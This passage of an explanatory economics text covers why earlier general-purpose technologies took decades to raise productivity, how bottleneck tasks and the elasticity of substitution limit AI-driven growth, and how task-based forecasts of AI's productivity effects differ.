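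Even with full automation, today's economy would take time to reach Binder's maximum rate, because it has few robots and not enough machine tools to build many more. He estimates that the first doubling of total output would take several years. Investors would compete for the same machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might employ more people for a while. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in two. China, the best precedent in a large economy, doubled its generation between 2000 and 2006, so the first doubling would be somewhat faster than China's and the second about three times as fast.

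## Why new technologies take decades to raise productivity

Many companies have owned a new technology for decades before it did much for their productivity, even though they can build factories and power stations within a few years. Economists have studied this delay mainly in general-purpose technologies, which most industries can use and which keep improving long after their invention. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and many economists now add AI. Each of the older three had a long diffusion lag, the time between a technology's first use and its widespread, productive use. If AI has a similar lag, economic growth could stay near its present rate for many years while AI improves quickly.

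### Causes of delay

Early versions of a technology are usually poor. According to Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, steam engines before James Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to do the same work that his did with 12.5. Engines needed 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and only 2 by the early twentieth.

A new technology also has to become cheaper than the old one, which may be improving too. Until the 1850s, water power cost most American manufacturers less than steam power.

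Users then have to learn what the technology is good for. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the Detroit Edison Company offered in 1905 to lend manufacturers electric motors and install them for free. Motors did not raise productivity automatically, so the company's engineers sold advice along with the electricity.

A new technology may need other inventions before it can raise productivity. Engineers in Cornwall ran high-pressure steam engines early in the nineteenth century, but these engines were not profitable in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s.

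Finally, firms have to reorganise their work. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) includes new skills, new regulations and new habits of mind among the changes that a general-purpose technology requires, and he expects them to take decades. The causes of delay also reinforce one another. For example, many people wait to buy a product until it has improved, but manufacturers improve it more slowly when few people buy it.

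### Steam: fast growth from a tiny base

Watt patented his engine in 1769. In 1800, British steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower and water wheels supplied 120,000. Steam power did not match water power until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock.

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. For the engines themselves, the calculation is

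contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + savings from cheaper steam power

He made a similar calculation for railways. All figures in the table are percentages, and the growth rates and contributions are per year.

| Period | Growth of steam power per worker | Engines' share of income | Contribution of engines | Contribution of railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
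| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam was slow to raise British productivity because it began as a tiny share of the economy. Steam power per worker grew by about 4% to 5% a year throughout, but even rapid growth in something that earns 0.1% of national income adds almost nothing to the total. Steam's contribution to growth peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, at only 0.38 percentage points a year, when British output per person was growing by about 1% a year.

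These figures leave out any help that steam gave to other inventions. Crafts argues that steam gave little such help before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks it may have helped more later, when better engines made larger factories practical. Growth accounting also cannot show how the economy would have developed without steam. The small contributions are therefore compatible with Wrigley's argument that Britain could not have kept growing without coal. In 1800 a mill owner could still use a river instead of steam, but by 1907 steam supplied more than 50 times as much power as water.

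### Electricity: from one shaft to many motors

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and friction used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

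American manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, so a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some factories switched to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Workers could shut down one department while the others kept running, and coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving hardly reduced total costs.

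The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done, and cranes could move heavy parts overhead. Factories could be single-storey buildings with lighter roofs. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker told a technical meeting that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. His examples came from firms that had chosen to convert, so they probably overstate what an average factory would have gained.

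Unit drive nevertheless became the usual method only in the 1920s. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and electric utilities had to offer cheap power. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

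Productivity rose late in this process. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified fastest.

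Electricity was probably not the only common cause of faster productivity growth in American factories. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to organise work well and keep experienced staff. British factories also electrified quickly between the wars, but their TFP growth rose only from 0.6% a year before 1913 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. This suggests that electric motors alone would not have raised TFP growth in American manufacturing to 5% a year. In the whole American private economy, TFP grew by about 2% a year in the 1920s.

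### Computers: the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By a measure David helped construct, American TFP growth fell from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% between 1966 and 1989. Economists proposed three explanations for what became known as the Solow paradox: the statistics failed to capture the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains were still to come.

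David argued for the last of these, using a comparison with electric power that he first published in 1990. Computers provided only 0.56% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% by 1990. He judged that computers had spread through the economy by the late 1980s about as far as electric power had spread through factories by 1900, two decades before the surge in manufacturing productivity.

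He also thought personal computers had done little to change how people worked together. Firms bought general-purpose machines and software instead of systems designed for particular tasks. Employees produced more and better-looking documents, while many of the new machines served mainly as terminals for the old mainframes.

Productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s. The table gives estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American business outside farming. Crafts used these estimates for comparison with steam. All figures are in percentage points a year.

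| Source of growth in output per hour | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in computers, software and telecoms equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| TFP growth in the industries that make them | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Other investment | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| TFP growth in the rest of the economy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing accounts for the whole acceleration in productivity growth after 1995. The gain came from faster progress in making computers and from firms buying more of them. If firms had learned to organise their work around computers, as the electrical analogy would predict, most of the gain should have appeared as TFP growth in the rest of the economy. TFP growth there slowed slightly. The faster productivity growth lasted only until the mid-2000s.

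Crafts also doubts that there was ever much of a paradox. Even between 1974 and 1990, computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth, far more than steam did in its best decades. Part of the gap comes from how American statisticians count improvements in computer quality, but Crafts estimates that this part is modest. He suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers so soon.

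### How long technologies take to reach each country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. The average was 45 years after invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) applied a similar method to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and fourth-generation mobile networks 2.

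Their fitted trend is

ln(lag in years) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

It implies that a technology invented 62 years after another has half the lag. A technology invented in 1882 would take 39 years to reach the average country, and one invented in 2022 would take about 8. Generative AI spread much faster. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) notes that ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its release in November 2022, because the internet and the necessary devices were already in place.

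The downward trend in adoption lags may be partly an artefact of the data ending in 2023. A technology invented in 2009 cannot show a lag of 40 years, and countries it has not yet reached are left out of the average. Physical technologies also still spread slowly. Fink and his colleagues date both the personal computer and the electric car to 1973, but the computer took an average of 14 years to reach a country, while the car took 37.

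These lags also measure only when a technology arrives. Output depends more on when it becomes widely used, which can be much later. The United States had electric power stations by the early 1880s, but electric motors did not drive half of its factory machinery until just before 1919.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from the way statisticians measure investment. National accounts record an investment when a company buys a machine, but when its employees spend a year redesigning their work around the machine, the accounts mostly record their wages without counting the redesign as an investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson show how this omission causes official figures to understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

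Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units a year, then assigns 10 people to reorganising its work for two years. Measured output falls to 90 units a year and productivity appears to drop by 10%, although those 10 people are producing something of value. In the third year they return to their old jobs and output rises to 103, so productivity appears to jump by 14%. The firm has in effect invested 20 units and now earns 3 a year on them, a return of 15%, as it might from a machine. On a chart, measured productivity traces a J shape, dipping and then rising above its starting point.

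For a whole economy, the relationship is roughly

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − i × (growth of hidden investment) + k × (growth of hidden capital)

Here i is hidden investment as a share of output, and k is the share of income that comes from the capital this investment has built up. Both growth rates are relative to the rest of the economy. Suppose that early on i is 2% and hidden investment grows by 50% a year, while k is 1% and hidden capital grows by 30% a year. Measured growth is then 0.7 percentage points too low. If hidden investment later stops growing, but k has reached 4% and hidden capital still grows by 15% a year, measured growth is 0.6 percentage points too high.

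Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would raise the level of American total factor productivity (TFP) in 2017 by 15.9%. That is a little under 0.4 percentage points a year over 40 years. The correction is large but much too small to explain the fall in TFP growth that puzzled economists in the 1980s.

Hidden investment could not conceal an AI-driven boom for long either. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, such investment would have to rise by another 1% of GDP every year. After five years it would have grown by 5% of GDP, twice what the United States was spending on data centres in late 2026.

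### Which delays apply to AI

Poor early versions should hold AI back less than they held back steam. A mill owner who wanted a better engine had to buy one, whereas an AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day, and most of them need no new equipment. Prices are also falling much faster for AI than they did for steam. The real cost of steam power halved between 1870 and 1910, while Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI result falls each year to about a sixth of the previous year's level. A shortage of chips could slow the fall in AI prices.

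Learning to use AI may also take less time, because people can give it instructions in ordinary language. AI can do some of its own installation too, for instance by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that much of what experts know has never been written down, so AI can't read it. The essay's account of AI's technical limits is out of date, but this objection is more about missing information than ability. A capable system could pick up such knowledge by watching people work and asking them questions, as a new employee does, though that would take time in each workplace.

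Regulation can delay a technology that already works. Genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to approval, according to WIPO. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because approval was simpler there. The Gradient's essay cites the London Underground, which still employs drivers although technology that could do some or all of their work has existed for decades.

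Trust and liability can limit the gains even where AI is legal. A hospital has to know who is responsible if an AI system misses a tumour, and it may require a doctor to check every result. If checking takes 30% of the time the doctor used to spend on the whole task, output per doctor can rise at most 3.3-fold, however fast the AI is. Other procedures cause similar delays. A bank whose AI prepares loan applications in minutes will not lend much faster if its credit committee still meets once a week.

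### Wide use and small measured gains

By late 2026, many Americans used AI at work but few used it heavily. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, compared with more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

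Financial results lag further behind. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. That share could stay flat while the effects grew at companies that already had them, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gains. However, Furman called the signs of higher productivity across the economy "debatable and not large". Kishtainy (2025) wrote in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that people were already calling this a productivity paradox.

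Simple arithmetic helps explain the gap. Suppose the 16% of workers who use AI every day produce 10% more and everyone else produces the same amount as before. Output per worker then rises by 1.6%, or about half a percentage point a year if the gain builds up over three years. Ordinary fluctuations in productivity could easily hide that. A gain this small could mean that AI is at the start of a long rise in productivity or that it isn't very useful in most jobs, and the figures cannot yet distinguish between the two.

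Electric motors took 20 years to go from a quarter of factory power to 78%. If AI spread among businesses at that pace, it would reach a similar share of them in the mid-2040s. David and Wright warn against such forecasts, because how fast a technology spreads depends on future policies and private decisions. The measures also differ, because a business counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for very little.

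### Replacing a worker instead of adding a tool

These delays may matter less if AI can replace a whole worker. A tool changes part of a job, so a firm has to rearrange the rest of the work around it. But firms already know how to take on a new employee. They assign a manager, give the employee access to the right files and correct their first attempts. An AI system that could do everything an office employee does might fit into the same arrangements.

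The history of electricity is only weak evidence against this argument, because motors replaced a much smaller cost than labour. Factories could easily replace a steam engine with a motor because nothing else had to change, but for the same reason the switch achieved little. Driving the machinery cost less than a tenth of the total, so halving that cost could save at most 5%. Labour receives about 65% of American income, so halving its cost would save about a third, even if firms never improved how they organised the work.

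New firms could go further by designing their work around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories did with unit drive. Older firms could then copy the methods that worked. British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing by the end of the 1930s, although Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. AI companies know the technology best, so they are likely to reorganise sooner than most. AI could therefore speed up their research well before it changes the rest of the economy.

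An artificial worker would still face regulation and questions of liability, perhaps more of both than a tool that a person supervises. A firm could avoid reorganising only if the artificial worker could do the entire job. If a person still had to handle some tasks, the firm would have to divide the work and decide who checks what.

A shorter delay would also raise growth temporarily, even if the eventual gain were no larger. A technology that raises productivity by 50% adds about 1.4% a year if firms take 30 years to get the full gain, and about 4.1% if they take 10.

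## How tasks that resist automation limit growth

Even after firms have reorganised their work around AI, the tasks it can't do may hold back the rest. A builder who gets architectural drawings free and in seconds still has to wait for the bricklayers. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes one version of the idea, the O-ring theory, which Kremer published in 1993. The theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a loss that better engines would not have prevented.

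### Free and unlimited output of some tasks

Suppose that production needs many equally important tasks, and that X is the amount of each one that gets done. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is

Y = (average of X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, both exponents are −1, and the formula becomes

1/Y = average of 1/X

Let X start at 1 for every task, so that Y is also 1. If half of the tasks become free and unlimited, 1/X falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the others. The average of 1/X is then 1/2, and output is its reciprocal, so output only doubles. If 90% of the tasks become free, the average is 1/10 and output rises tenfold. The last tasks matter most, since going from 90% to 95% doubles output, the same proportional gain as from the first 50%.

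These figures assume that workers don't change tasks. Output rises more if people did all the tasks at the start and those whose tasks become free move to the remaining ones. When half of the tasks are free, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so X rises to 2 and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. When 90% are free, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers and output rises 100-fold.

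If a share s of tasks becomes free, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay in their current tasks and by (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) when they move to the remaining tasks. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is assumed to be below 1.

| Elasticity | Half free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
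| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The larger figures are based on the assumption that newcomers are as good at the remaining tasks as existing workers, and that those tasks need only labour. An accountant would need years of training, a van and tools to work as an electrician. The figures that exclude movement of workers are therefore a better guide to the first few years, and those that include it are a better guide to later decades.

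*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Chips have become vastly more powerful, but people's productivity has not risen in proportion because they still have to decide what to compute. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer.

According to Conversable Economist, Jones also calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result if workers do not move to other tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double.

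Output also grows more if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. In a similar example from Jones and Tonetti, cognitive labour earns a third of income and the elasticity is 0.3, which again gives a gain of just under a fifth. If other labour and capital earn a third each, and the displaced workers double the labour available for physical tasks, the gain rises to about 48%. If the capital used in the remaining tasks eventually doubles as well, output rises 2.4-fold, which is a large but still limited one-off gain.

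### Baumol's cost disease

When productivity grows much faster in some industries than in others, the products of the fast industries become cheap. People don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so spending shifts towards the slow industries, whose products become relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

Overall growth slows as a result, because it is an average of the industries' growth rates weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose people spend half of their money on goods, where productivity grows by 4% a year, and half on services, where it grows by 0.5%. Output grows by about 2.25% a year at first. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5 and workers are free to move, goods make up only 15% of spending after a century, and growth has fallen to about 1%.

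The standard example is farming, which employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945 and 2% in 2000, according to White House figures quoted in *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). Aghion, Jones and Jones note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that farming's share of GDP has been falling towards zero, and that manufacturing's share is falling in many countries. But farming's decline is not clean evidence of a low elasticity, because people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price stays the same.

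### Steady growth while automation continues

American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for the past 150 years, although Baumol's argument implies that it should have slowed. Aghion and his colleagues show that automation could explain this steady growth if it kept moving tasks from the group where productivity rises slowly to the group where it rises quickly.

In their model, machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, and the workers concentrate on what is left. The multiplier for workers who move then gives the long-run growth of output per worker:

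growth = x / (1−σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year (x), output per worker grows by 2% a year. People do 37% of tasks after 100 years and 5% after 300, but growth does not speed up. Labour can still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the tasks machines do become cheap while the tasks people do stay scarce.

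The result depends on the pace of automation. With σ at 0.5 and machines that never improve, capital's long-run share of income in the model is

capital's share = (growth + depreciation) / saving rate

If the economy saves 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, capital's share of income is 35% when the automation rate, x, is 1% a year. It reaches 100% when x is 7.5% and the economy grows 15% a year. If automation is any faster, labour becomes irrelevant in the long run, and growth then depends only on how fast the economy can build machines.

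Aghion and his colleagues concede that this steady path requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If machines also improve at the tasks they already do, either growth or capital's share of income will usually rise. The model therefore shows that 150 years of automation need not have accelerated growth, but leaves open whether future automation will.

### How much past growth came from better machines

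Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at tasks, and try to measure how much faster they improve than people. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better at the task, while a person would hardly have improved. Jones and Tonetti note that a college graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices than one in 1950.

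Their accounts split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at given tasks and all other sources of TFP growth. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do.

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti start from labour productivity growth, which was 2.3% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that firms automated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks adds about 2.4% a year (1.7 / 0.7), which leaves −0.1% for the baseline. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so the machines' lead comes to about 3.6 percentage points a year.

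This is a minimum, because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. The last column below shows how much TFP growth each sector would have lost if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after the starting year.

| Sector | Starting year | Remaining tasks automated, % a year | Machines' lead, points a year | TFP growth lost |
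|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Farming | 1950 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

If machines had improved but kept doing the same tasks, private business would have lost most of its growth. As Baumol's argument implies, the machines' share of costs would have shrunk, so each further improvement would have helped less.

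The weakest part of the accounting is its estimate of the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace was half as fast, the gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The finding that machines improve much faster than people across the whole economy therefore depends on a language model's estimates of past automation. The finding is more secure for computers, where the gap would still be 2 points.

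### Projections to 2040 and 2060

Jones and Tonetti then use these estimates to simulate the future. In their model, part of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research.

If AI continues the historical pattern in private business, growth accelerates very slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, income per person in 2060 is 19% higher than it would be with steady growth, and in their March draft it is 13% higher. In a newer run, which Jones presented in May, income is about 4% above the old trend by 2040 and 15% above it by 2060. A gain of 15% over 40 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to annual growth.

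In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the May run, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, more than twice the actual American rate, so its dates are too early even if the mechanism is right.

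Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth becomes explosive. In the slower scenario, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so during that time no one could tell from growth figures which path the economy was on.

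For the case in between, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, Jones and Tonetti give a rough test for whether growth keeps accelerating without limit:

(people's improvement + x / (1−σ)) / growth of total output > 1

With the historical pace, the ratio is (0.5 + 2.4) / 3, or just under 1. With a pace of 4% a year, as in computers, it is about 2. An elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would raise the first ratio to about 1.3, so whether the slower scenario levels off depends on a modest change in the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti (2026) changed their value from 0.5 in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, to 0.3 in the March draft and 0.2 in a July blog post.

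### How fast the remaining tasks could go

Bayesian Investor's post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas the slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. He forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

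The formula from Aghion and his colleagues shows how fast automation would have to be. The last two columns give growth in output per worker from automation alone, if the economy can build machines quickly enough.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Years to automate half of them | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 41 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4.2% (computers) | 17 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
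| 21% | 3.3 | 30% | 42% |

Growth of 30% with an elasticity of 0.3 would require automation to proceed about twelve times as fast as in the past. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 makes a much smaller difference than this speedup, so the dispute is mostly about how fast automation will proceed.

Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost no evidence about recent AI. Bayesian Investor points out that AI systems can now learn many kinds of task, and that METR's measurements show them completing ever longer ones. But those measurements cover cognitive tasks. The post extends the pattern to physical ones, citing progress in robot dexterity and arguing that what remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution because, as Jones notes, their development has taken more than 20 years since a successful desert race in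 2005.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's equations a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. Coey argues that companies would instead direct their research at the bottlenecks, where success pays best. This is a fair criticism, though companies have long had good reason to automate nursing and building work and have made slow progress. Abundant AI researchers could speed this up if progress has been slow for lack of research effort, but not if the nature of the work is the obstacle.

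Coey also suggests that AI might help people with bottleneck tasks without replacing them. For example, an electrician might find faults faster with AI's help. The model leaves this out because its machines can only take over a task completely. If such help made people 2% better each year at the tasks they kept, and some tasks stayed human permanently, long-run growth would be about 2% instead of 0.5%. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to model.

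### Cognitive work runs ahead of physical work

AI could automate nearly all cognitive work well before much physical work. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) therefore divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In an article for Transformer, they define the intelligence sector as whatever people can do virtually, purely by processing information. The physical sector needs machines and bodies, which multiply much more slowly than software.

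They call the resulting limit "intelligence saturation". If physical inputs stay constant, extra intelligence adds less and less. Kording, a neuroscientist, told Penn Today that a more intelligent person could probably restack a pile of books faster, but their hands would still need a minimum amount of time.

Physical inputs need not stay constant, however. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which machines do all the physical work but need a person or an AI system to direct them. Intelligence and machines are complements there too, but investment can increase the supply of machines, the scarce input. If robots can do all the physical work, the physical bottleneck is how fast factories can make them; otherwise, it is the supply of human physical labor, which investment cannot increase.

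*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates how long the gap between cognitive and physical automation could last. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often harder to automate than tasks they find hard. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as an hour of cognitive work, and the supply of computing power grows by 22% a year. AI then takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

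The dates themselves mean little. Bara's workforce is only about half a million people, and the figure used for a year's supply of computing power is closer to what the world's AI chips can do in a second. The gap of about 80 years does not depend on either figure:

gap in years = ln(ratio of computing costs) / growth rate of computing power

If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years. If physical work also needed only a thousand times as much computing power as cognitive work, the gap would be ten years. Robots might be limited by training data or the quality of their hands rather than by computing power, in which case the formula would not apply.

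How much the economy could grow during the gap depends on the elasticity. Bara sets it at 1, so output grows about half as fast as computing power, or 10% a year, even while people do all the physical work. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would level off at twice its starting value.

Some human tasks might never hold back growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), whose model Bara extends, distinguishes bottleneck work, which continued growth requires, from supplementary work, which it does not. Restrepo expects growing computing power to eventually automate all bottleneck work, though people might keep some supplementary work. Bayesian Investor makes a similar point about two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades, caring for dementia patients and playing professional sport. An economy could double its factories and power stations without automating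 either. But if people spent most of their extra income on such services, measured GDP would still grow slowly.

### Evidence on the elasticity

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour many times, and the results are almost always below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of estimates that favours 0.3, and two recent studies that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates combine two responses to rising wages. Firms do more of the tasks that machines already perform, and they also give machines new tasks.

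Even this range leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 90% of tasks became free and workers did not move to the remaining tasks, output would rise 2.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and tenfold with 0.5. The estimates also come from fairly small changes in wages and prices, so they are weak evidence about what firms would do if AI made cognitive work a thousand times cheaper. Firms might then find it profitable to redesign whole products to need less human work.

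In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones reports that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, and he attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans. This fits the weak-link argument, but evidence from one occupation is not enough to estimate an elasticity for the whole economy.

Computers provide a broader test. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If the elasticity had been above 1, falling prices alone should have raised the share. The decline is therefore good evidence that the elasticity was below 1, though values of 0.3 and 0.7 would both fit. The share also depends on how many new tasks computers take over, so if it now rose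 for many years, that would suggest that AI was taking over tasks faster than cheaper computing was reducing their cost.

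## Forecasts of AI-driven growth and the assumptions behind them

Economists who forecast AI's effect over the next few years usually start from the tasks workers do. They estimate how many of these tasks AI can do, how many of those tasks firms will give it, and how much each one will save. Two papers from 2024 used this method and reached estimates that differed by a factor of ten. Forecasters who expect growth of 10% a year or more add assumptions that the method leaves out, mainly about research, robots and how fast the economy can build.

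### Multiplying shares of tasks

The formula is

TFP gain = tasks affected × share adopted × cost saving × labour's share

A saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the saving times that part's share of all costs. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of costs and becomes 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 1%. AI saves wages, which are only part of the cost of a task, so the percentage saved on wages is multiplied by labour's share of that cost.

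The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool where readers can try their own values. Daron Acemoglu wrote one of the two papers, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel wrote the other.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
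| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel chose the higher value for every input. Each is at most three times the lower value, but together they raise the estimate by a factor of about ten. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, which dates from 2023. This is a serious weakness in a ten-year forecast.

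*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives newer values for the inputs. In late 2025, tasks for which people made significant use of Anthropic's Claude took up 14% of American working time, counting tasks where it only assisted at half weight. AI could already do more, since this measure covers only what people were using it for. In Census surveys, 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and about a quarter did a year later. Because these firms use AI for only some of their work, Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 it did about 10% of the work in the affected tasks. They estimate the cost saving at 26% to 36%, based on trials and data on leading firms.

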